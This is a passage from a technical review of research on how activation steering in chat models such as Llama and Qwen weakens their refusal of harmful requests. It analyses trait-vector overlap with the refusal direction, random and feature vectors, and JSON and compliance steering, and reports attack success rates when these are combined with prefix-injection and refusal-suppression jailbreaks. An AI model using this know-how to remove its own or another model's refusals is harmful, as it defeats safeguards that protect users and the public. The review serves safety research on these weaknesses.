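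Some overlap between directions in the residual stream is unavoidable, even if each neuron represented a single concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, much like a steering vector that is active only in certain contexts. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of these neurons (32 layers of 14,336), but its stream has only 4,096 dimensions. The neuron research does cast doubt on the idea that models pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. If they mostly don't, a large cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction probably reflects a relation that the model learned or one that the researchers' data introduced.

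A model could learn such a relation because traits occur together in its training text. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *PERSONA*, a study of personality steering, that their vectors for nervousness and carelessness point partly in the same direction. They suggest that texts about anxious people also tend to describe lapses of attention. Li, Yang and colleagues found a similar relation in Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors for neuroticism and conscientiousness had a cosine of −0.36. They also compared the cosines among the five traits in four models from three families, and the patterns correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 for every pair of models. Arbitrary packing would be very unlikely to produce such similar patterns in models that different companies trained separately. However, the researchers built every model's vectors from the same 200 pairs of sentences per trait, which may account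 for part of the similarity.

Safety training could also link other traits to refusal. It teaches a model to help with most requests and decline a few, so the direction for a trait such as cooperativeness might end up opposite the refusal direction. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning models to have backdoors and other unwanted behaviours reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. They did not study refusal training, but if it works the same way, it would draw on neurons that already handle things like caution, apology or disapproval, and steering vectors for other traits could easily involve those neurons too.

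The contrast data may also contribute to the overlap. If the texts that show an attribute are also texts that safety training taught the model to decline, the average difference between the two sets of activations includes a refusal component, whatever the attribute is. One of the vectors that Li and colleagues tested comes from questions about opposing LGBTQ rights. A chat model processing an answer in favour of that position may well produce activations related to refusal. Li and colleagues chose traits without an explicit link to refusal so that the overlap would not be trivial, but for this trait that choice looks doubtful. They didn't test whether the data caused the overlap. This could be tested by writing pairs in which both answers are equally objectionable and checking whether the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction shrinks.

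### Overlap and attack success in six models

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that overlap matters for safety. They steered six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and the versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for nine traits:

- sycophancy, openness and hallucination
- corrigibility, survival instinct and a preference for short-term reward
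- coordination with other AI systems
- opposition to LGBTQ rights
- a form of self-awareness, in which the model describes itself as a good text model

For each model, the researchers picked a layer where steering strongly changed the answers to harmless prompts, then tested steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both on their own and with two simple jailbreaks: prefix injection, which tries to control how the answer begins, and refusal suppression, which restricts its wording.

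Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points, though some effects were larger. Li and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-14B, the self-awareness vector raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a jailbreak brought it to 80%. Under jailbreaks, some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points. The largest changes overall were the rise of 57 points and the fall of 50.

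Those extremes are far from the average. Across all vectors and strengths, the mean absolute change without a jailbreak was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. With a jailbreak, it ranged from 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 20.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

At a strength of 1.5, the vectors for sycophancy, openness and self-awareness generally raised the attack success rate. The vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Negative strengths had roughly the opposite effects, which suggests that steering didn't merely disrupt the models. If it had, we'd expect both signs to move the rate in the same direction. This partly makes up for the lack of a random-vector control. A general loss of ability is also an unlikely explanation, since scores on two knowledge tests mostly held steady, though Llama-2-7B lost up to 8.5 points on one of them.

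To test whether overlap predicts these effects, Li and colleagues first computed how steeply the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the strength of each vector:

slope(v) = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

Then they fitted a straight line for each model across its nine vectors:

slope(v) = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂) + error

If overlap drives the effect, γ₁ should be negative, because vectors that point towards refusal should lower the attack success rate. For each test, the table gives the R² of the fit (the share of the variation between vectors that the line accounts for) and the average reduction in the effect when the researchers removed the refusal component from the vectors.

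| Model | R² without jailbreak | R² with prefix injection | R² with refusal suppression | Cut in effect after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 10.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 24.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19.1% |

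Under prefix injection, the setting that the paper emphasises, R² was at least 0.85 in five models and 0.02 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. The low value is weak evidence against the cosine as a predictor, because steering changed that model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average in this setting, which left very little variation to predict. In the other two settings, the cosine also predicted the effect in Qwen2.5-3B.

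High R² values from nine vectors warrant some caution. Li and colleagues describe two groups of cosines, one positive and one negative. A line through two well-separated groups fits well even if the cosine predicts nothing within either group. The six models also aren't six independent tests, because their vectors come from the same nine datasets. If a dataset contains answers that provoke refusal, it could produce the same cosine and the same side effect in every model.

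### Do larger models react more strongly?

The fitted line was steeper in larger Qwen models. Under prefix injection, γ₁ was about 1 in the 3-billion-parameter model, then −125, −181 and −193 in the three larger ones. In the largest, a 0.1 higher cosine was associated with a slope 19 points lower per unit of strength, which amounts to a difference of about 29 points at a strength of 1.5. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to how closely a steering vector aligns with the refusal direction.

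The results without jailbreaks don't show this trend: γ₁ was −22, −27, −20 and −29, in order of model size. Under prefix injection, γ₁ ranged from −37 in Llama to −125 in Qwen among the three models with about seven billion parameters, so model family seems to matter as well as size.

These slopes are also hard to compare across models, because the push along the refusal direction depends on the vector's length as well as its cosine, and the regression includes only the cosine. If the vectors are longer in larger models, the same cosine produces a bigger push and a steeper slope. The layers also differed between models, for instance layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 46 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. A fairer comparison would express each push as a fraction of the distance between harmful and harmless requests in that model. For now, the trend is weak evidence that steering larger models is more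 dangerous, but it is a reason to test them.

### False refusals move the other way

If overlap changes a general tendency to refuse, it should also affect harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested this in the Qwen models with the two vectors at opposite ends of the range. Increasing the strength of the self-awareness vector, which points strongly against refusal, lowered the false refusal rate. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, raised the rate sharply.

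So the vectors that seem to improve safety do so at least partly by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. This fits the two-dimensional example, where one push moves harmful and harmless requests alike. Zhao and colleagues also found that the refusal direction is largely separate from the direction for harmfulness, so a vector could change how readily the model refuses without making it better at telling which requests are harmful.

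### Why removal recovers so little

Cosine similarity with the refusal direction r̂ accounts for most of the variation in effect between steering vectors, but removing the refusal component from the vectors reduces their effect by only about 11 to 25%. Overlap with r̂ therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. If it did, removing that component should have eliminated nearly all of the effect.

R² measures how well the cosine predicts which vectors have large effects, and it could predict them well even if it were only correlated with the real cause. Removing r̂ tests how much of the effect passes through it.

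A simple calculation shows that both results could be right. Suppose refusals actually respond to some direction r*, and the estimated direction r̂ has a cosine of ρ with it. Suppose too that the rest of r̂ is perpendicular to the steering vectors. A vector with a component a along r* then has a component ρa along r̂. This shrinks every vector's measured overlap by the same factor, so among vectors of equal length the cosine predicts the effect as well as before. But removing r̂ leaves most of the component that matters:

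v⊥ · r* = a − (ρa)(r̂ · r*) = (1 − ρ²)a

A 20% cut corresponds to ρ² = 0.2, or a ρ of about 0.45. That value is plausible because the three kinds of refusal vector that Cheng and colleagues compared had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.42.

The same arithmetic applies if r* is a sum of several refusal directions, such as those in the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Li and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and in the abstract of their published version they attribute the effect to overlap with a "subspace" of refusal. They also suggest that later layers rebuild the refusal component.

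Part of the gap may come from how they measured the effect. They averaged absolute changes in the attack success rate, so random increases and decreases add up instead of canceling out. With 100 requests, a few borderline answers can flip for reasons unrelated to refusal, and removal wouldn't prevent that. This matters most without jailbreaks, where the average changes were only a few points. It can't explain why Qwen2.5-14B still showed an average change of 17.4 points under prefix injection after removal, compared with 20.6 before.

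Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If r̂ is a poor estimate, or only one of several refusal directions, removing more of those directions from the vector should reduce the effect much further. If later layers rebuild the signal, the effect should persist however many directions researchers remove at the steered layer, and they should be able to measure a change in the refusal component at later layers.

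The removal test is evidence that overlap causes part of the effect, even though removing it cuts the effect by only about 20%. Taking out a component with a cosine of 0.2 shortens the vector by just 2%, so the shorter length can't explain a cut that large. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction with the same cosine to the vector. Without that control, the best estimate is that overlap with the usual refusal direction causes about a fifth of the effect, and overlap with other refusal directions may cause much of the rest.

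### Personality traits in Llama

Li, Yang and colleagues tested the overlap account on personality vectors, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They added each trait vector at eight neighbouring layers, with a length of 1 and a strength of 1, and subtracted it to steer towards the low end of the trait. They used about 380 harmful requests from eight areas, including medical advice, privacy and violence, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

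| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Attack success, steered high | Attack success, steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

Neuroticism was the only trait whose vector pointed towards refusal, and steering towards it gave by far the lowest attack success rate. The sign of a trait vector's cosine with the refusal direction correctly predicts which end of the trait is more dangerous for every trait except extraversion, whose cosine is close to zero. Across all five traits, the cosine has a correlation of about −0.97 with the gap between the attack success rates at the high and low ends of the trait. Five traits is a very small sample, but the result agrees with what Li and colleagues found for other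 traits in other models.

The effects of steering didn't match the meaning of the traits. When Li, Yang and colleagues described the personality in the system prompt instead of steering, the careless version of the model answered 41.4% of harmful requests and the conscientious version 5.4%. With steering, the conscientious version answered more than the careless one. The two methods differed most for a persona that was both conscientious and agreeable, which had an attack success rate of 3.8% with prompting and 81.8% with steering. The reversal appeared in all eight areas.

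Excessive steering strength doesn't seem to explain this contrast. The researchers had another model rate how strongly the answers to 50 everyday prompts expressed each personality. A steering strength of 1 came closest, among those they tried, to matching the effect of the system prompts. They also describe the harmful answers from the conscientious and agreeable version as coherent and on topic.

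But the results in the table are hard to reconcile with the overlap account. With a neutral personality and no trait vector, Llama answered only 3.8% of the requests. All ten ways of steering raised that rate, even the ones that push towards refusal. In the two-dimensional example, reversing a harmful vector makes the model safer, so subtracting the conscientiousness vector should have strengthened refusal. Instead, the attack success rate rose to 29.5%.

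The sizes of the pushes lead to the same conclusion. If we treat the refusal direction as the same in each layer, the cosines for conscientiousness at the eight steered layers add up to a push of about 1.4 against refusal. The distance between the average harmful and harmless activations grew from 2.5 at layer 8 to 7.7 at layer 24, so a push of 1.4 could plausibly make the model comply with many requests it would have refused. But steering towards low neuroticism raised the rate to 62.5% with a push of only about 0.6 against refusal. Steering towards low conscientiousness also had a large harmful effect, even though it pushes towards refusal by 1.4.

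These numbers probably combine two effects. One depends on the sign of the vector and follows its overlap with the refusal direction. The other raises the attack success rate whichever way the vector points, which overlap with a single direction can't explain. High neuroticism therefore looks protective only compared with the other steered versions, since its attack success rate of 8.7% was still higher than the unsteered model's. Testing random vectors would help show how much of the second effect is general disruption.

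### Where the pattern disappears

The neuroticism result held in only one of the four standard models that Li, Yang and colleagues steered, Llama-3.1-8B. In the other three, attack success rates were, if anything, slightly higher with high neuroticism than with low: 11.3% versus 10.3% in Gemma-3-27B, 2.8% versus 2.5% in Qwen3.5-9B, and 4.8% versus 2.2% in Qwen3.5-27B. In Gemma, all the single-trait vectors gave rates between 9.5% and 11.5%, close to the 10.7% for a neutral prompt.

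In Qwen3.5-9B, all five cosines with the refusal direction had the same signs as in Llama, but the single-trait vectors hardly changed the model's behaviour, with rates between 2.5% and 8.0%. Overlap of the right sign is evidently not enough for a steering vector to reduce safety.

Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have safety mechanisms that resist this kind of steering. Alternatively, the vectors may have been too weak. They used a strength of 1 in all four models but matched it to the effect of prompts only in Llama, and a vector of length 1 has less effect in a model with larger activations. Some combinations of traits did have an effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Adding vectors for high conscientiousness, high extraversion and low agreeableness brought the rate to 44.5%. One vector may be too weak to reach a threshold that several reach together, but interactions between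 the traits could equally explain the result.

The reversal for conscientiousness appeared in one other model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In a smaller test at the same strength, steering towards conscientiousness and agreeableness gave an attack success rate of 51.2%, compared with 33.8% for low conscientiousness. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model of the same size, showed no clear reversal even at four times the strength.

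### A second study of personality

Feng and colleagues measured safety in Qwen2.5-7B using AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. They made a separate vector for each end of each trait by contrasting the model's answers under prompts that encouraged or suppressed it, and added the vector at one layer. Steering towards nervousness lowered the attack success rate from the unsteered model's 25.3% to 21.1%. The Llama study didn't find a reduction below the unsteered rate. Steering towards calm left the rate almost unchanged, at 25.0%.

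The two studies also found similar effects for openness. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for inventiveness raised the attack success rate by 4.5 points, while the one for preferring routine lowered it by 4.8. Their results for conscientiousness conflict. The vector for carelessness raised the rate by 3.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Llama-3.1-8B steering towards low conscientiousness was much less harmful than steering towards high. Feng and colleagues' vector for dependability doesn't resolve the conflict. It changed the rate by only 0.4 points, but it also barely changed how dependable the model seemed, because the unsteered model already scored 93.5 out of 100.

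All the changes in Qwen2.5-7B were small. Even with 500 requests, the standard error at a rate of 25% is about two percentage points. So the effect of nervousness is suggestive, and somewhat more credible because it agrees with the Llama result.

Feng and colleagues' vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a positive cosine with each other, yet one lowered the attack success rate and the other raised it. To predict how much a new vector would reduce a model's safety, researchers would have to compare it with that model's refusal directions, because neither the trait's name nor its similarity to another trait is a reliable guide.

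## Loss of refusal without overlap

A steering vector can weaken refusal even when it has almost no component along the refusal direction. When a vector does overlap with that direction, the overlap still leaves much of the effect unexplained. Li and colleagues removed the overlapping component from their vectors, and about four fifths of the effect on attack success remained.

Some evidence supports two other explanations. Steering may disrupt the model's computations in general, so that refusal fails along with other behaviour. It may also change the first few words of the answer, and the model then tends to continue in the same way. Either effect could also occur alongside overlap.

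### Random vectors

To test for general disturbance, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*The Rogue Scalpel*, 2025) tried 1,000 random directions on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In the February 2026 version, they added the vectors at the middle layer, making them 0.75 times as long as the average activation in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 times as long in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama answered harmfully in 4.6% of trials (one vector and one request each) and Qwen in 3.8%, compared with a reported 0% without steering.

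An earlier version of the paper reports a rate of 10% for Qwen2.5-7B, with vectors three times as long and applied at an earlier layer. Longer vectors don't always produce more harmful answers, though, because very strong steering turns the output into nonsense. Korznikov and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the answers and instructed it to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. People checked 100 answers labeled harmful, one for each request, and agreed with the label on 94. They didn't check answers labeled safe, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

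Sparse autoencoder features weakened refusal about as much as random vectors did. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features also produced harmful answers in 4.6% of trials. The paper concludes that features are 1 to 4 points worse than random vectors, but that gap seems to come from a test with a single request.

The paper also gives two counts of the features that led to harmful answers on at least five requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. The lower count is more plausible because it is close to the number of random vectors that did the same in this model (387), and features and random vectors led to harmful answers at the same average rate. The higher count also appears in the earlier version of the paper, in which features led to harmful answers in 11% of trials.

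### How a random vector could weaken refusal

A random vector has very little overlap with any particular direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, one that is 0.75 times as long as the activation typically has a component along the refusal direction of about

0.75 / √4096 = 0.75 / 64 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2% of the activation's length. It is also as likely to point towards refusal as against it. A vector of the same length with a cosine of −0.2 would push against refusal by 15% of the activation's length.

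The overlap stays small even if the model has several refusal directions. A random vector's component within a space of k dimensions is about 0.75 × √(k/4096) of the activation's length, which is 2.6% for a five-dimensional cone like those Wollschläger and colleagues found. To reach 15%, the space would need about 164 dimensions. Direct overlap therefore probably doesn't explain most of the harmful answers under random steering.

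A random vector could still weaken refusal by making every other signal relatively smaller. In Llama and Qwen models, each attention and MLP module rescales its input to a standard length before using it. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so adding one that is 0.75 times as long stretches the total by a factor of

√(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25

Rescaling shrinks every signal already in the activation to 1/1.25 = 0.8 times its former size. The next module therefore receives a refusal signal that is 20% weaker, even though the steering vector barely overlaps with the refusal direction. Steering with the reversed vector would have the same effect.

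The two-number model from the previous section refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 1.5. In that model, this dilution would turn refusals into answers only for requests whose signal starts between 1.5 and 1.875. Most harmful requests probably start well above the threshold, which would explain why random vectors seldom succeed. This is only a calculation, and it would take an experiment to show how much dilution matters in real models.

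### Harmful directions that don't oppose refusal

Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that worked on one category of harmful request was often barely more likely than average to work on another. This doesn't fit well with dilution, which should affect the same borderline requests whichever random vector causes it. They did find that features that worked on the hardest categories were slightly more likely to work on easier ones. A small general effect could produce that weak pattern, but something more specific must explain the rest.

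Some features were also far more harmful than others. If every trial had the same independent 4.6% chance of success, a feature would work on 4.6 requests on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. The most harmful feature worked on 35, which is too many to explain by chance, so the direction of the vector matters.

Yet the most harmful features didn't point against refusal. The 30 worst had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction, compared with a typical chance value of 0.016. The seven with individually listed values ranged from −0.022 to 0.024, and four were positive. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that simple alignment with the refusal direction isn't the main cause, and they suggest interference with nonlinear circuits. They compared the features with only one refusal direction, so some features may oppose a different one.

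Successful random vectors probably also share a small component that favours compliance. Averaging them cancels out whatever they don't share, and the averages were about four times as harmful as ordinary random vectors, even on new requests, although the gain varied widely between models. If the vectors had succeeded only by disturbing the model, their average should have behaved like any other random vector. Comparing the averages with known refusal directions would show whether the shared component is ordinary overlap, too small to detect in a single vector.

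A smaller experiment found less effect from random vectors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines how models refuse questions that they would otherwise get wrong. Adding vectors in three random directions left these refusals unchanged when the vectors were no longer than the activation. When the vectors were longer, one of the three partly removed the refusals. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Korznikov and colleagues. With three vectors and about 30 questions, an effect of 4.6% would change only about four answers. Refusals for lack of knowledge may also work differently from refusals of harmful requests.

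### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals usually begin, and has much less influence on what follows, an idea known as the shallow-alignment hypothesis. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, use it to explain why steering for harmless purposes weakens refusal. They split the probability of an answer y to a request x into two factors:

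P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

The first factor describes how the answer opens, and the second describes how it continues. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and, after any other opening, gives a harmful answer half the time. Its attack success rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. If steering reduces refusal openings to 80%, the rate rises to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, even though the model is no more likely to continue harmfully after a given opening.

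A steering vector can make refusal openings rarer without weakening the refusal signal, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens must sum to 1. A model turns each token's score s into a probability by computing eˢ and dividing it by the sum of these values for all tokens. In a made-up case with three possible openings, "I" (as in "I cannot") has a score of 5, "Sure" has 2 and an opening brace has 1, which gives "I" a probability of 94%. If a vector for structured output raises the brace's score from 1 to 6, the probability of "I" falls to 27% even though its score is still 5.

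Xiong and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Using 125 harmful answers written by another model, and harmless answers for comparison, they measured how much steering changed the prediction at each token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then levelled off.

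This result shows where steering changes the predictions most, but not that the early change causes the harmful answer. The test supplied the harmful answer in advance. After several tokens of that answer, the next token is fairly predictable with or without steering, so we'd expect the divergence to shrink anyway.

Other evidence suggests that a response's opening strongly affects whether the model refuses but doesn't fully determine it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, several interventions made a model start with a refusal word. The model then refused about a third of the time, whichever intervention had produced that word, which fits the idea that the interventions work through the first token. In the other two thirds of cases, the model answered anyway. The experiment was small, with 30 questions for each intervention.

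Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar with harmful requests when they steered Llama-3.1-8B with a "brand identity" feature through a public steering service. Some answers opened with a disclaimer, in one case a refusal, but then provided what the user had asked for. This suggests that the opening alone doesn't determine whether the rest of an answer is safe.

### Steering towards compliance and JSON

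Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful, one to make it more compliant and one to make it write in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Both had the intended effect. For example, compliance steering lowered false refusals from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B.

The compliance vector says little about loss of refusal without overlap. The researchers paired 100 harmless instructions with a refusing and a complying reply, extracted the direction that separated the two, and reversed its sign so that it pointed towards compliance:

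v_comply = −v_refusal

The way this vector is built makes it a reversed refusal vector. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the attack success rate on 400 harmful HarmBench requests from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak. So a refusal vector built entirely from harmless instructions also controls refusals of harmful ones. This agrees with Joad and colleagues, who found that directions from many kinds of refusal have similar effects.

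The JSON vector is a better test because nothing in its construction involves refusal. Xiong and colleagues compared 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON and took the difference in means, u, scaled to length 1. They then set the strength separately for each token:

c = z̄ − h · u

where h is the current activation and z̄ is the average projection on u when the instruction is present. This raises the JSON signal to the level that an ordinary instruction would produce and no further, so steering of unusual strength is a less likely explanation for the side effects. Even so, the attack success rate in Llama-2-7B rose from 0% to 11.5%.

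JSON steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B in 77% of cases without steering and 88.75% with it. Two other attacks' success rates rose by 4 and 6 percentage points, but with only 50 requests, that is two and three extra answers.

The effect looks more or less serious depending on which model is used to recognise refusals. Xiong and colleagues also measured refusals on SorryBench, another collection of harmful requests, using two such models. The table shows the refusal rates without steering and with the JSON vector.

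| Model | Small rejection classifier | Fine-tuned Mistral judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85% → 75% | 90% → 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25% → 23% | 86% → 83% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% → 70% | 90% → 85% |

The two judges put the unsteered refusal rate of Llama-3-8B at 25% and 86%, so at least one of them must be badly wrong about that model. For the other two models, the classifier measured a drop in refusals more than twice as large as the other judge did. The classifier may miss refusals written inside a JSON object. The increase in harmful answers from Llama-2-7B is more convincing, because it was measured by a judge that checks for harmful content and amounts to 46 answers out of 400.

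Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors also make the model represent harmful requests as harmless. They plotted activations from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that neighbours stay close together, and drew a line between the harmful and harmless requests. With compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, and with JSON steering 58.2% did.

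These percentages don't reflect how much each kind of steering reduces refusal. They are nearly equal for compliance and JSON steering, but compliance steering lowered this model's refusal rate on SorryBench by 14 or 56 points, depending on the judge, and JSON steering lowered it by only 2 or 3. The map also distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues call it qualitative.

The proposed mechanism for the shift is itself a form of overlap. If a model detects harm from a score w · h, adding αv to h changes the score by α(w · v), which is zero unless v overlaps with w. The direction w would represent harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found to be largely separate from refusal. So the JSON vector could overlap with the harmfulness direction even if it has no overlap with the refusal direction. Computing its cosine with both directions would be a simple test.

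Answer format can also affect refusal without any steering. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that models refuse questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity less often when they have to reply with a single letter. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations pointed more along the refusal direction for open-ended questions that the model refused than for multiple-choice ones. A required format may therefore weaken the refusal signal itself, well before the model selects its first token. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in activations was close to zero.

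According to the abstract of a later version of *Steering Externalities*, vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safeguards, so the effect is not limited to vectors that change the answer's format.

### Reversing the sign

Overlap predicts that the effect reverses with the sign of the steering strength, as it does for the refusal vector itself in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, while general disturbance predicts similar damage either way. We can therefore split the change in attack success rate, Δ, into two parts:

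reversing part = [Δ(α) − Δ(−α)] / 2

constant part = [Δ(α) + Δ(−α)] / 2

The table shows the changes Li and Kasneci report for three models, in percentage points, averaged over vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. These results are for a strength of 1.5 and a jailbreak that restricts the wording of refusals. The last two columns are calculated using the formulas above.

| Model | Change at −1.5 | Change at 1.5 | Reversing part | Constant part |
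|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −17.0 | +27.3 | 22 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −8.9 | +33.0 | 21 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +13.2 | +36.7 | 12 | 25 |

In the Qwen models, flipping the sign of the steering direction reverses most of the effect, as expected from overlap. Most of the effect in Llama does not reverse, which at first looks like strong evidence for general disturbance.

The Llama figures probably make the constant part look larger than it is. Without steering, this model answers very few harmful requests, so a vector that strengthens refusal can hardly lower that rate. Suppose one vector weakens refusal at positive strengths and strengthens it at negative ones, and another does the reverse. The strengthening would barely show, so the average rate would rise in both directions even if both vectors worked only through overlap.

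But averaging can't explain the results for personality vectors in the same model. Li, Yang and colleagues found that steering in either direction along each of their five vectors raised the attack success rate, so the effect in Llama-3.1-8B does seem to have a real constant part. Its size is hard to explain, because the personality vectors gave rates of 8.7% to 81%, while random vectors gave 4.6%. Li, Yang and colleagues steered at eight layers and Korznikov and colleagues at one, so the disturbance could have built up across layers.

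### Weighing the explanations

The studies behind these explanations differ, so they are hard to compare directly. Li and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both steered Qwen2.5-7B and used the same 100 requests. Without jailbreaks, the trait vectors changed the attack success rate by 2.9 points on average, while random vectors raised it by 3.8. On those figures alone, the trait vectors look no more dangerous than random ones.

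Vector length is the biggest problem with this comparison. Korznikov and colleagues scaled each vector relative to the model's activations, while Li and colleagues did not rescale theirs. If the trait vectors were much shorter than the random ones, they did similar damage with a much smaller disturbance. The average for the trait vectors also includes weak steering strengths, and it counts reductions in attack success as well as increases.

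Li and colleagues also steered this model at a later layer (19 of 28) than Korznikov and colleagues, who used the middle layer. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on a related Llama model, random vectors did the most damage in the middle layers and much less in late ones, so random vectors might have had a smaller effect at layer 19.

The judging also differed for incomprehensible answers, which Li and colleagues left out of the calculation and Korznikov and colleagues counted as safe. If 8 out of 100 answers are harmful and 20 are incomprehensible, the first method gives a harmful-answer rate of 10% and the second 8%. This probably matters little here, because fewer than 5% of answers were incomprehensible in nearly all of Li and colleagues' tests.

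The vectors also came from very different data. Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about traits, some on topics close to what models refuse. The JSON vector came from ordinary requests, autoencoder features come from patterns in a model's activations, and random vectors don't depend on data. The large cosines with the refusal direction appear in the trait vectors, whose data was the most likely to introduce them. Overlap may therefore be common among trait vectors and rare among autoencoder features.

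Even with these differences, general disturbance can't explain why the effects in Li and colleagues' study varied with the steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and roughly reversed when the vector's sign was flipped. Such disturbance also seems too weak to explain the largest effects. Random vectors led to harmful answers in 1% to 13% of trials, depending on the model, while the self-awareness vector led Qwen2.5-14B to give harmful answers in 42% of trials without a jailbreak.

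The most harmful autoencoder features have cosines close to zero with the usual refusal direction, so overlap with that direction can't explain their effect. It may not explain the JSON vector's effect either.

A change in the opening tokens is better seen as a later step that several causes could share. A vector that opposes refusal makes "I cannot" less likely, and one that favours JSON makes an opening brace more likely. Either vector may lead the model to start an answer, which it then continues. This shared step would also help explain why steering and jailbreaks reinforce each other, since prefix injection targets the same few tokens.

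Steering therefore probably weakens refusal in several ways. When a vector has a large cosine with the refusal direction, much of the loss of refusal comes from the vector's effect on the refusal signal. Strong steering in any direction adds a smaller risk, and a few directions are dangerous for reasons no one has yet identified. The evidence for overlap comes mainly from Qwen2.5 models, and much of the evidence for the other effects comes from Llama models, so the relative importance of these effects may differ between model families.

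### Experiments that could separate them

The explanations predict different results in four tests:

| Explanation | Reverse the sign | Use a random vector of equal length | Remove the refusal component from the vector | Let the unsteered model write the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with refusal | Effect reverses | Little effect | Effect disappears | Effect shrinks |
| General disturbance | Effect stays | Same effect | Effect stays | Some effect stays |
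| Change in the opening only | Effect disappears or reverses | Little effect | Effect stays | Effect disappears |

Comparing a trait vector with a random vector of equal length needs some care, because the two may not disturb the model equally. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. A random vector lies mostly in the directions with little variation, while a trait vector lies mostly in those with a lot, because it comes from real activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a better control, a direction learned from real activations after shuffling the labels. For a trait vector, researchers could shuffle the labels that mark which texts have the trait, take the difference in mean activations between the two resulting groups, and scale it to the length of the real vector.

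Researchers should also run these controls with jailbreaks. In Li and colleagues' study, prefix injection raised the average effect in Qwen2.5-7B from 2.9 to 13.5 points, but Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors only on plain requests. If jailbreaks amplify the effect of random vectors just as much, then disturbance accounts for more of the danger than the current results suggest.

Li and Kasneci came close to testing disturbance at constant length. They trained a direction, removed it from each steering vector, and restored the vector's original length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 12.5% with the original vectors and 2.3% with the corrected ones, compared with 1.5% without steering. A vector's length therefore doesn't determine how much damage it does. The result doesn't completely rule out disturbance, because the training rewarded refusal. In the Qwen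 models, the rate was lower with the corrected vectors than without steering, so these vectors may push towards refusal and offset a remaining disturbance.

A more direct test would restore the refusal signal inside the steered model. At a later layer, let h be the activation without steering and h' the activation with it. Researchers can replace h' with

h' + (r̂ · h − r̂ · h') r̂

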